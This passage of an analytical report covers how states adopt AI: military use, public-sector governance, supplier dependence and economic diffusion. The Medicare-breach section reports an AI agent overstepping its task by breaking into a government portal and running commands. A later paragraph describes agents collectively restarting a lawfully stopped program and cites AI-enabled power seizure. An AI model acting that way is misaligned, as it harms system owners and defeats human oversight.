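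The March estimate comes from Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) and the September one from Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. The Pentagon missed its end-of-August target by about five weeks, although the Korean journalist 정 (2026), summarising the BBC's report in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, describes it as about two months late. The whole replacement took just over seven months, much less than the 12 to 18 months the contractor feared.

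We should be careful about inferring much from this. Emil Michael, the official who gave the 90 percent figure, had led the negotiations with Anthropic and had a strong incentive to report a smooth transition. He didn't explain whether the figure counted systems, users or tasks. He also said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude, whereas the staff and contractors interviewed in March had mostly considered Claude the best. Both could be true, because the models improved in between. We know when Claude was gone, but we don't know when its users had recovered, because nobody has published a comparison of how much work they got done before and after.

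The Pentagon also had the unusual advantage of three domestic suppliers, Google, OpenAI and xAI, that had strong models and were eager to replace Anthropic. A smaller state would probably need longer to switch, especially if the old supplier's engineers had done the integration. According to Fortune (2026), Michael admitted in March that Anthropic had become "deeply embedded" while its rivals had been less aggressive in sending engineers to work alongside customers. By September he was calling the reliance on a single model a mistake. Kahn pointed out another problem with switching, which is that people keep checking for the old model's mistakes while the new one makes different ones.

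GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI service, has spread much faster than Maven but is less closely connected to military work. The Pentagon launched it in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, for more than three million soldiers, civilian employees and contractors. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026. The service may handle sensitive but not classified data. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems, because GenAI.mil offered no way to build agents, connect other software or work inside an email inbox. This is one person's estimate, but it suggests that a model is much more useful when it is connected to the tools people work with.

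### China's purchases and trials

China's military began adapting foreign open-weight models before DeepSeek became famous. In 2024, researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army (PLA) described ChatBIT, a model for military questions. They had made it by retraining an early Llama model from the American company Meta on only about 100,000 military dialogues. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but this had no practical effect once the researchers had the weights.

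DeepSeek gave the PLA a strong domestic alternative in January 2025. By March, a PLA hospital had approved a 70-billion-parameter version to suggest treatments to its doctors. A Reuters investigation published in October 2025 found a dozen PLA tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek and only one that mentioned its rival Qwen. The state arms company Norinco had shown the P60, a vehicle that used DeepSeek and could reportedly carry out support tasks on its own at 50 kilometres an hour. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University reported that their DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task they said would have taken human planners 48 hours.

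This is good evidence that the PLA wants these models and that Chinese firms can quickly build things with them, but much weaker evidence that combat units rely on them. A tender is only a request to buy, and the Xi'an result measures how fast a program ran through simulations its own developers had chosen. Human planners who covered 10,000 scenarios in 48 hours would also have had only about 17 seconds for each, so they can't have been doing the kind of planning a real staff does.

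China has the industrial base that Russia lacked in 1904. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined 2,857 AI-related contract awards from the PLA in 2023 and 2024 and found that the suppliers included many young private companies and universities as well as the traditional state arms firms. Combat experience is harder to acquire, and the PLA has few officers who know how information goes wrong in combat because it hasn't fought a major war since 1979. Realistic exercises can replace some of this experience, but only if commanders are willing to let the system fail in front of their superiors.

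### Ukraine's battlefield data

Ukraine has far less money than either country and no frontier developer, but it has more recent data from a large war than anyone except Russia. OCHI, a non-profit Ukrainian system, collects video from more than 15,000 drone crews. Its founder told Reuters in December 2024 that it had stored two million hours of footage since 2022. Another system, Avengers, was using AI to find about 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week. Delta, a shared digital map that volunteers began developing before the full-scale invasion, lets units combine such sightings with reports from other sources.

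Most of the AI on Ukraine's drones is small image-recognition software, not a frontier model. It is useful because Russian jamming often cuts the radio link between drone and pilot in the last few hundred metres. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in March 2025 that software that steers the drone over this stretch raises the success rate from 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. At the midpoints of those ranges, the average number of drones needed for one hit falls from about seven to fewer than one and a half. Bondar's figures aren't from a controlled trial, and results vary greatly with weather, terrain and the pilot's skill.

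Ukraine also rewards drone teams for recording their strikes. The teams upload video, officials verify it, and the teams receive points to spend on drones and other equipment in an online shop. Mykhailo Fedorov, then the minister for digital transformation, told the Guardian in November 2025 that 400 units were taking part, up from 95 in August. The government learns which equipment works and gets verified footage that could help train future software. However, the scheme may also tempt units to chase points instead of the targets that matter most to their commanders.

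Suppose a drone fails on 20 percent of its missions. Every two weeks the enemy finds countermeasures that multiply the failure rate by 1.03, and each software update multiplies it by 0.95. After a year with an update every two weeks, the rate is:

20 × (1.03 × 0.95)²⁶ ≈ 11 percent

With only one update in the whole year, it is:

20 × 1.03²⁶ × 0.95 ≈ 41 percent

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how slow purchasing can make good equipment much less effective by the time it arrives. A drone that would have worked very well in January may fail twice as often by December, even though nothing in it has broken.

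Ukraine is making its battlefield data valuable to allies. In January 2026 it opened a secure environment, built with Palantir, where developers can train models on the data. Fedorov, who became defence minister that month, said that allies would also be able to train their own AI on it. But Russia is learning from the same war. Ukraine also has access to foreign satellites, communications and intelligence, which makes it a poor example for a country that would have to fight alone.

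### Does commercial AI help weaker armed forces catch up?

Ukraine seems to support the view that commercial technology spreads military power quickly. Within a few years, it built effective systems from cheap drones, ordinary chips and widely available software. Chinese researchers had a military chatbot soon after Meta released the model it was based on. The United States had the strongest developers, yet some of its officials worked faster at home than at work. This fits Horowitz's prediction that large, established armed forces will struggle when an innovation requires major reorganisation.

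But Ukraine already had a large software industry, whose engineers volunteered or joined the army, and the war made delay extremely dangerous. Ding and Dafoe emphasise such civilian links, but few countries at peace will have the same motive to act quickly. Maven also shows what an established power can do through persistence. A country that copied Maven's software would still lack the satellites that supply the data, the missiles used to act on that data and the officers who spent years learning to use the software.

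The two theories conflict less if we apply them to particular uses of AI and not to AI as a whole:

| Use | Money required | Organisational change required | Likely spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating and summarising intelligence | Low | Low | Fast, even to small services |
| Finding weaknesses in computer networks | Low to medium | Low for a small expert team | Fast |
| Guiding small drones past jamming | Low per drone | Medium, including new units and supply | Fast in war, slower in peace |
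| Sharing targets across all the armed services | High | High | Slow, and mostly among strong powers |

The balance therefore depends on which of these uses decides a war. Cheap AI should make a weak state much more dangerous to attack, because the state can defend itself with drones and small teams. AI will probably help much less with a long campaign far from home, which needs ships, aircraft, satellites and practice in coordinating them. Better agents can't replace that practice or the experience of working under fire.

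### Telling a demonstration from a fielded capability

Armed forces have good reasons to exaggerate what they can do, and sometimes to hide it. An analyst can compare the available evidence with these signs:

| Evidence | Suggests a demonstration | Suggests a fielded capability |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | A trade show or a rehearsed exercise | Ordinary units use it for months |
| Operators | The supplier's engineers | Soldiers who passed a regular course |
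| Contracts | A tender or a single pilot | Repeat orders, repairs, spare parts and training |
| Organisation | A speech about transformation | New manuals, posts and promotions |
| Disruption | Perfect links and power | Exercises with jamming, power cuts and decoys |
| Results | Speed in a simulation | Faster decisions or fewer munitions per target in operations |
| Removal | Nobody's work changes | Users complain and their work slows down |

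On the public evidence, Norinco's vehicle and the Xi'an simulation belong mostly in the middle column. Maven belongs in the right-hand column, as did Claude by March 2026. The best evidence for Claude's place there came from the attempt to remove it, when staff were slow to comply and went back to spreadsheets. Analysts rarely get to see a tool removed, but a supplier's outage or an expired licence can provide similar evidence on a smaller scale.

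Secrecy hides many of these signs, particularly in intelligence services. Routine paperwork is often easier to find than evidence of results, because an army that depends on a system has to advertise for instructors, order replacement parts and tell thousands of soldiers how to use it. If none of this paperwork appears over several years in a country that normally publishes its tenders, the capability is probably still limited to a laboratory or a few specialist units.

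## Deciding who may use the model and who answers for it

Someone in the benefits office has to decide which claims the model may handle, notice and correct its mistakes, and switch it off if necessary. An army headquarters needs people to do the same for military tasks. A state's governance capacity is its ability to do these things.

Publishing a law or a strategy is only the start. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, compare AI policy in seven countries and the European Union. They point out that a statute can create a duty, but that mandates and budgets determine whether anyone can carry it out. Their own scores cover only what governments have put on paper, so an analyst who wants to know whether the capacity exists has to look for its parts:

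| Part | Staff and law it takes | Signs that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Named authority for each use | A senior official with the legal power to make the decision in question | Officials blame "the system" |
| Written limits | Lawyers and people who know the work | Staff use the model for anything, or avoid it altogether |
| Access control | Security engineers, and rules on who may see which records | Shared accounts, or former staff who can still log in |
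| Records of what the system did | Engineers, and a legal duty to keep the records | Nobody can reconstruct last year's decisions |
| Independent audit | Auditors who can read those records and whom the minister can't dismiss | The only reports come from the agency or its supplier |
| A way to contest decisions | Reviewers who can overturn a decision, and a right to reasons | The agency loses appeals and carries on as before |
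| Incident reporting | Duty officers, a deadline and a definition of an incident | The government learns of failures from journalists |
| Power to stop the system | An official who can order it, and a practised fallback | Nobody dares to switch it off |

Records take little storage. Suppose the benefits office has changed its procedure and now issues 1,500 decisions a day, using 50,000 tokens for each. The full text comes to about 300 megabytes a day, so a year's worth would fit on a laptop. The office should also record the model and harness versions, and any changes the official made to the draft.

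People cost much more. If each of the 75 appeals a day estimated earlier takes two hours, the office needs about twenty reviewers, half the number of officials who issue the decisions. Keeping one duty officer available at all times takes about six people, because a week has 168 hours and an official works about 32 of them after leave and training. Several agencies could share these duty officers, but each agency needs reviewers who know its rules.

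An official may find it hard to use the power to stop the model, even though that power is easy to write into a policy. If the office went back to having officials sign every decision, its output would fall to 600 a day, and after two weeks 9,000 more claimants would be waiting. An official is much more likely to order a stop if the office has practised the old procedure and can borrow staff.

### Robodebt

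Australia's Robodebt scheme estimated welfare recipients' fortnightly income by simple division, without a language model. The Department of Human Services, now called Services Australia, compared the income recipients had reported with figures from the tax office. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office often had only annual totals. From 2015 the department divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight, unless the person could prove otherwise.

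Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, and claims a benefit only while out of work. The annual total is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit is A$500 and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 (invented rules, but typical in form), the software concludes that the student should have received only A$50 in each of the 13 fortnights without work:

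13 × (A$500 − A$50) = A$5,850

The student owes nothing but receives a demand for A$5,850, and has to find old payslips to disprove it.

Officials investigated about 20,000 such discrepancies a year before the automated scheme, which processed as many as 20,000 a week. A federal judge later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

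The government had several chances to stop. In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in another department advised that this kind of averaging was inconsistent with the law. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averaging alone couldn't establish a debt. The department neither appealed nor changed the scheme, and the tribunal didn't publish rulings of that kind, so other recipients didn't hear about it. The Ombudsman investigated the same year, but a Royal Commission later found that officials had misled the Ombudsman. The government stopped averaging only in November 2019, when it faced a test case in the Federal Court.

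Australia had an appeals tribunal, an outside investigator and competent lawyers. But a successful appeal cancelled only that person's debt, and nobody with the power to stop the scheme acted on what the ruling implied for everyone else. An analyst should ask what an agency does with similar cases after it loses an appeal. More staff or better software would probably not have helped much, because the software did what the department wanted and senior people had reasons to avoid being told that the scheme was unlawful.

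### The Medicare breach

Services Australia also suffered the first known breach of an Australian government system by an AI agent. In June 2026 OpenAI set an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it turned to Services Australia's Medicare statistics portal, where it found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page. It read parts of the program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

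Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament:

| Date in 2026 (Australian Eastern time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox meant for tips from the public | 83 |
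| 11 September | Services Australia's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the weakness is real | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber coordinator learn of it | 92 |

OpenAI accounts for 83 of the 92 days. It found the incident while reviewing billions of past agent runs, then took at least 29 more days to send an email. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and said it should have responded better. But Services Australia evidently hadn't detected the intrusion itself, and its best channel for such a warning was an inbox that staff checked once a day.

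The prime minister's department (PM&C) reviewed the government's side in its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, which calls the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. The review also finds that the government had designed and tested its procedures for malicious attacks, not for a novel incident of this kind. Because officials weren't sure how new the incident was, they didn't consider its wider implications early.

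The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) had already found in June 2024 that Services Australia's arrangements for managing cyber incidents were only "partly effective", according to GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024). The ANAO's audit report records that the agency agreed to ten recommendations. An analyst should find out how many of its auditors' recommendations an agency has completed, because an agency can accept recommendations without carrying them out.

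On 10 November the Australian government announced a dedicated AI safety regulator. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the regulator could penalise developers that breach security obligations, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report incidents to the government quickly. The review also suggested making it a crime for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from causing harm. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* says developers would also have to assess risks and keep the government informed of their safety frameworks. The government plans to legislate in 2027.

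A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. If OpenAI had been required to report within 72 hours of recording the incident, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August, at least 26 days earlier but still 57 days after the breach. Shortening the rest depends on better monitoring by developers and by the agencies that run the websites. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes an earlier proposal for powers to make organisations disclose quickly when they lose government identifiers. Those powers would probably not have applied here, because OpenAI's agent was the intruder.

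The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where people to test models and investigate incidents would come from. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet recommends exploring staff exchanges with AI developers. These would bring in scarce skills quickly, but the regulator would then depend on people with ties to the companies it may have to penalise.

### Rules for government use

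In the United States, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office required federal agencies to appoint a chief AI officer and publish a yearly list of their AI uses. For "high-impact" uses, such as those that largely determine whether someone receives a benefit, an agency also has to test the system beforehand, assess its effects, monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight and offer people a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to meet these stricter requirements or stop using the system, though the chief AI officer can grant written waivers. An agency can therefore comply with the memorandum while exempting its riskiest system, so an analyst should read the waivers as well as the list of uses.

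The EU's AI Act classifies many public uses as high-risk, including decisions on essential benefits. A public authority that uses such a system must assign trained people with the power to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months, assess its effects on fundamental rights and explain its role to people affected by a decision. The Act has banned some practices, including certain kinds of social scoring, since February 2025. Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but a later regulation revised the schedule for several of them, as Prabhakar and colleagues note.

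Australia has relied on existing laws and made each agency responsible for AI in its own field, as the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe* sets out. Since September 2024, most federal agencies have had to name an official accountable for AI and publish a statement on how they use it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* advises organisations to make one named executive accountable for dealing with attackers' use of AI and for the organisation's own use. The government also dropped a planned advisory body of AI experts. *Australia’s official plan for AI safety isn’t much more than a single dot point* (Bello y Villarino and Fraser, 2026) criticised that decision three months before the breach.

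Britain has the reverse problem. Its AI Security Institute has plenty of testing expertise, but the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that the institute isn't a regulator. It relies on developers' voluntary cooperation, which doesn't guarantee they will disclose incidents. The committee lists ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any power to halt a model's deployment.

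All these rules need people to carry them out. Prabhakar and colleagues list staff who can buy and test a system, monitor it and decide when to retire it, as well as lawyers, auditors and specialists in each field. Human oversight is particularly easy to fake. An official who signs 150 decisions in a 7.4-hour day has about three minutes for each, which is too little time to read the evidence. If expert checks find that 5 percent of the model's drafts are wrong, and officials reject only one draft in 500, they are approving nearly all the wrong ones.

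### When the supplier holds the keys

A government can own the building, the chips and the disks and still need a supplier's permission to run its model. A licensed copy may have to fetch a decryption key from the developer each time it starts, or contact a licence server every thirty days. A contractor may hold the only administrator accounts. Control over updates is easier to overlook. Chip drivers, security programs and serving software often install any update that carries the supplier's digital signature, so whoever controls the signing key can change what the machines do.

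On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including machines in hospitals and airports, even though their owners had full physical possession of them and had done nothing wrong. Foreign law can also compel a supplier to hand over data. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that the company couldn't guarantee it would never have to give French citizens' data to the American authorities, although it said this had not happened.

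There is little public evidence on how common such dependence is in governments. The nearest comparison is from finance, where a late 2025 review by Australia's financial regulator found that banks, insurers and retirement funds relied too heavily on outside AI suppliers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Australia Regulator Threatens Enforcement for Poor AI Controls* (2026).

A state can test whether the site runs without outside help by cutting its outside connections, switching everything off and having the state's own staff start it again. The site then has to run for longer than the longest licence period, since a copy that must contact its licence server every thirty days can pass a one-week test. An analyst who can't watch such a test can check the contract for who holds the encryption keys, who signs the updates and whose employees have administrator accounts.

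Developers have a legitimate reason to keep the keys: to stop thieves from copying the weights. A contract can allow for this by having a third party hold a spare key and release it if the developer goes bankrupt or stops supporting the model. An open-weight model needs no key from the developer, but the government may still depend on a contractor's passwords or a chipmaker's drivers. The risk that a foreign government orders the supplier to stop is a separate problem, which is part of keeping the capability current.

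### Does governance slow adoption?

In July 2026 Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, announced an AI office in his own department to replace the case-by-case approach. The opposition said the office would only create more bureaucracy, according to FBC News' *'Just more bureaucracy'* (2026). Rules can slow work down, as the Pentagon's months-long software approvals suggest.

The British committee argues the opposite. It wants AI to spread throughout the economy and thinks this "will not happen if AI is not trusted". It offers little direct evidence that better regulation would raise adoption, but some past cases support the argument. In 2020 a Dutch court ordered the government to stop using SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud, partly because people couldn't find out how it worked. Unclear rules also discouraged staff from using Copilot in one of the British trials.

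The best evidence on cost is Robodebt, whose designers skipped the legal work that might have delayed it. According to the Royal Commission, the government expected to save about A$4.8 billion, but it saved A$406 million and spent A$971 million. In 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

The benefits office can compare the harm from delay with the harm from a faulty system. If a review delays its new system by three months (65 working days), the office makes 900 fewer decisions a day than it could have, or 58,500 in all. If it starts at once and a fault makes 5 percent of decisions wrong for a year of 250 working days, it will issue 18,750 wrong decisions. Correcting them, at half a day each, would occupy all forty officials for 234 working days.

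The office can avoid most of both problems. It could start with a few claims and have an expert check 300 random decisions every month. If 5 percent are faulty, the expert would expect to find about fifteen faults. This takes one person about twenty days a month and delays nobody. A committee that spends three months on a policy document without looking at any decisions may find no faults. Much therefore depends on which checks a government chooses and whether it applies them to every use. Both the American memorandum and the EU Act reserve their strictest duties for uses that can seriously harm someone, so an official who wants help with a slide presentation shouldn't need an impact assessment.

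### Capable states with weak checks

A government that has the chips, engineers and data can use them against its own population. Surveillance used to require enormous numbers of people. In 1989 East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff for some 16 million inhabitants. Suppose the government of a country of 50 million wants a model to read everything its people write, at 10,000 tokens per person per day, or 5.8 million tokens a second. At the 1,000 tokens a second per chip assumed earlier for officials' questions, it would need about 5,800 chips costing $350 million, and a smaller model would be much cheaper. The state would still have to collect the messages and act on the results, but it would no longer need huge numbers of people to do the reading.

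China's system in Xinjiang, which predates modern language models, gives some idea of the consequences. Police there fed data from checkpoints, phones and informants into a single platform that flagged people as suspicious. According to a leaked document published by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang during one week of June 2017, and officials sent 15,683 of them to internment camps. The system did very well by the measures of the previous sections, with integrated data, trained users and quick decisions, but no court would hear the cases of the people it flagged.

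Armed forces could also use AI to escape civilian control. In 2025 Tom Davidson and colleagues at the research group Forethought argued that leaders who want to seize power have always needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and that obedient AI systems could replace them. This hasn't happened anywhere, and most armies still need people for nearly everything they do. But civilian control can also weaken without a coup. In *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) analyze an imagined system by hand and show that several AI agents, each acting within its permissions, could together restart a program that civilian authorities had lawfully stopped.

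A foreign or private supplier can limit what a government does with a model, as Anthropic did when it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance. A government that holds the weights and controls all access to them no longer depends on suppliers whose interests may differ from its citizens', but then only its own courts, parliament and auditors can restrain it.

The rules for government use offer little help here. The American memorandum doesn't cover national security systems, the EU Act excludes military and national security uses, and Australia's policy leaves out defence and the intelligence agencies. Other rules apply in these areas, but much of their detail is secret. An analyst can still check whether a parliamentary committee has staff with clearance to read the systems' logs, whether judges ever refuse a surveillance request, and whether the government can dismiss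 its inspectors at will. President Trump dismissed about seventeen inspectors general in January 2025. Eight months later, a judge ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but didn't reinstate the inspectors.

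## Spreading use through firms and the workforce

Private firms do most of a country's work, so a state that uses AI well only in its ministries and armed forces will see little effect on its economy. Economists and political scientists have long asked why some countries gained much more than others from steam, electricity and computers. The country that gained most was often not the one that made the breakthrough.

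### Ding's theory of diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, who co-wrote the study of electricity and armed forces described earlier, offers an explanation in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He thinks a country's rise depends more on how widely it spreads a general-purpose technology, one that keeps improving and has uses in most industries, than on whether it dominates a "leading sector", a new and fast-growing industry such as cotton textiles or chemicals. The conventional view is that dominating a leading sector makes a country rise. Ding explains in *Research*, an online summary of his work, that a general-purpose technology has to spread for a long time before it affects the whole economy.

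According to the theory, several advanced countries usually have the main breakthroughs at about the same time, and none can keep them to itself. The countries differ in how many of their firms can put the breakthroughs to work. Where most firms can, productivity grows faster for decades, and the country can eventually turn its wealth into military and political power. As a rough formula:

national gain = share of the economy using the technology × gain where it is used

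If a country has the best models and they raise productivity by 30 percent where they are used, it gains only 3 percent overall when a tenth of its economy uses them. A country with slightly older models that raise productivity by 25 percent gains 10 percent if 40 percent of its economy uses them. Ding told Kuo (2025), in *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?*, that leadership depends on the channels between places like Silicon Valley and places like Iowa City within a country.

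The share depends largely on what Ding calls skill infrastructure, the education and training systems that give large numbers of people the engineering skills a technology requires. For AI, Ding told the Swiss bank UBS, the baseline is a developer who can take an open-source model, retrain it on an industry's data and show how one company could use it. The number of such developers matters more than how good the best ones are. Training systems also turn scattered know-how into standard practice, so a small firm doesn't have to work everything out for itself.

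### Germany, Japan and the United States

The United States overtook Britain in productivity between 1870 and 1914, even though it sent its best chemistry students to Germany for their doctorates. In an interview with the China analyst Jordan Schneider, Ding credits interchangeable parts, which are made so precisely that any one will fit. American manufacturers used them in sewing machines, bicycles and many other goods. Universities across the country, many of them founded with grants of federal land, trained the practical mechanical engineers who spread the method.

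In the 1980s, many Americans expected Japan to overtake them. Ding puts Japan's peak at 85 to 95 percent of the American level, depending on the measure. Japanese companies led in consumer electronics and some chip components, but the country's other industries, particularly services, were slower to adopt computers. In The New Bazaar's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024), Ding attributes much of this lag to how the two countries trained software engineers. Japan's education ministry controlled the curriculum and favoured a few centres of excellence, while American universities designed their own computer science courses. The United States also attracted programmers from abroad.

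Japan's stock and property markets crashed in the early 1990s, just as its productivity stalled, so it is hard to tell how much the shortage of engineers contributed to the stall. Ding accepts that fiscal and monetary policy also contributed.

### Objections to the theory

*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) contains reviews of Ding's book and his reply. David Kang argues that Japan never had a chance of matching the United States because it had far fewer people. China has four times as many people as the United States, so it needs only a quarter of the American income per person to have an economy of the same size. Ding answers that a great power needs an efficient economy as well as a large one. Japan's GDP also came closer to America's, reaching 71 percent of it, while China's is now around 65 percent.

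Daniel Drezner complains that we can recognise a general-purpose technology only in hindsight, and that its benefits arrive long after the politicians who would have to pay for the training have left office. Ding replies that patents give an early indication. Patents that cite machine learning, for example, come from a much wider range of fields than those that cite biotechnology.

Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen find a more serious weakness, which is that Ding doesn't specify which arrangements make good skill infrastructure. We may therefore end up judging a country's skill infrastructure by the country's success, the same circularity that critics found in Horowitz's theory of military adoption. Ding concedes the point but says that skill infrastructure has kept the same function as its form has changed from night lectures at mechanics' institutes to computer science degrees. A government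 can therefore use the theory to decide that it needs skill infrastructure for AI, but not to decide how to build it.

### China's diffusion deficit

Ding also tried to measure how well countries spread technology. In testimony to a US Senate committee, Ding (2023), in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, sorted indicators from the 2020 Global Innovation Index into two groups. Innovation capacity included the quality of a country's top three universities and the research spending of its top three firms. Diffusion capacity included the links between businesses and universities. Ding then averaged each country's world rankings:

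| | Innovation capacity | Diffusion capacity |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 11.9 | 26.9 |
| China | 13.8 | 47.2 |

China ranked almost level with the United States at producing new technology but 20 places lower at spreading it. Ding calls the gap between a country's two rankings a diffusion deficit, which was 33 places for China and 15 for the United States. Other figures in the testimony also show China behind in adoption. For example, over 85 percent of American firms used cloud computing in 2018, more than double the Chinese rate.

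The measure is limited because Ding decided which indicators belonged in which group, and because an average of rankings hides the size of the gaps between countries. Ding also counted universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, and found 159 in the United States and 29 in China. This count measures research, so it is an odd test of a theory about ordinary engineers. The testimony also repeated Ding's judgement that Chinese language models were "years, not months" behind. In the UK AISI tests described earlier, a leading Chinese model was only four to seven months behind at hacking. That error weakens Ding's forecast more than the theory, which predicts that leads in invention will be short.

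Newer evidence on AI adoption in China conflicts. The Wire China (2026) reported in February that adoption was still significantly lower than in the United States and other major markets. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) argues that China may be years ahead in deployment, with AI in its factories, ports, power grids and hospitals. Harvard's D3 describes a Chinese strategy of putting AI into many stages of physical production. China Innovation Watch's *China Gen-AI Market Insights April 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that use in Chinese industry rose from 9.6 to 47.5 percent in one year. Looser definitions probably explain part of this increase, and firms have a reason to report what the Communist Party's leadership has asked for. Still, China could well lead in factories and trail in office work.

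Ding still thinks the United States is better placed than China. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, he points to China's slow adoption of earlier information technology, its regulations and its shortage of skilled people. He told UBS that Chinese companies are also less willing to pay for AI subscriptions. In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), he calls the competition a "diffusion marathon" and criticises American officials for preparing for a sprint. He says in a South China Morning Post interview, excerpted in *China vs. USA* (2026), that the Trump administration has done much more to damage long-term diffusion than to help it. His main concerns are restrictions on foreign students and reduced support for universities and community colleges.

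### Electric motors in American factories

The economic historian Paul David explained why the gains take so long in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison's first central power stations opened in the early 1880s. By 1900, electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share didn't reach half until about 1920.

A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned a long shaft through the building. Belts connected the shaft to every machine. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel but changed little else. Machines that needed a lot of power still had to stand near the shaft, and a broken belt could stop a whole room.

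The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own small motor. Factories no longer needed heavy frames to hold up the shafts, so builders could put up lighter, single-story buildings. Managers could arrange the machines in the order of the work and stop one for repair while the others ran. But few owners wanted to scrap a working factory to get these benefits, and architects and engineers had to learn the new designs. Productivity growth in American manufacturing accelerated sharply in the 1920s, and David attributes about half of the acceleration to electric motors.

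### The productivity J-curve

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson describe the same delay in economic terms in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). A firm that adopts a general-purpose technology has to train its staff, redesign its procedures and reorganise its data. Official statistics mostly don't count the results as output, so productivity appears to fall while the firm is doing this work and rises later when the firm benefits. In a simplified form:

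measured output per worker = original output × (1 − s) × (1 + g)

Here s is the share of working time spent on training and reorganisation, and g is the gain from the changes completed so far. Suppose a parts manufacturer starts at 100:

| Year | Time spent on change (s) | Gain so far (g) | Measured output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 90 |
| 2 | 10% | 5% | 94.5 |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 109.3 |
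| 4 | 2% | 25% | 122.5 |

In the first year, the staff work as hard as before, but they produce 90 units of parts and 10 units' worth of know-how that the statistics don't record. The firm makes up its losses only in the fourth year. By then the statistics overstate its efficiency, because the know-how it is using doesn't appear in the accounts as an asset. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated that after correcting for such investments accompanying computers and software, American productivity in 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than the official measure.

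A failed project also lowers output, so a dip alone doesn't prove that a firm is investing wisely. An outside analyst should check whether jobs and procedures are changing. If the firm has only bought licences, output may not rise later.

### Evidence from firms

*The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, by McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), found that American manufacturers that adopted AI had productivity about 1.3 percentage points lower in the short run, based on data from tens of thousands of manufacturers in 2017 and 2021. Correcting for which firms chose to adopt raised the estimated loss to around 60 points, which seems too large to take literally for a typical firm. The data also predate ChatGPT, so they cover image inspection and prediction software more than language models.

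Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) found a more encouraging result in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, a study of more than 12,000 European firms. They used the adoption rates of similar American firms to separate the effect of AI from the tendency of better firms to adopt it. AI raised output per worker by 4 percent on average, without reducing employment. Medium and large firms gained most, and firms that also invested in training, software and data gained more than those that didn't.

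Most managers haven't noticed such gains. In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70 percent of the firms used AI, but more than 80 percent reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected productivity to rise by 1.4 percent over the next three years. A manager could easily miss an average gain of 4 percent in a firm whose sales vary by 10 percent a year. All these figures mostly describe firms before they had agents as capable as those of late 2026.

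### Which countries use AI most

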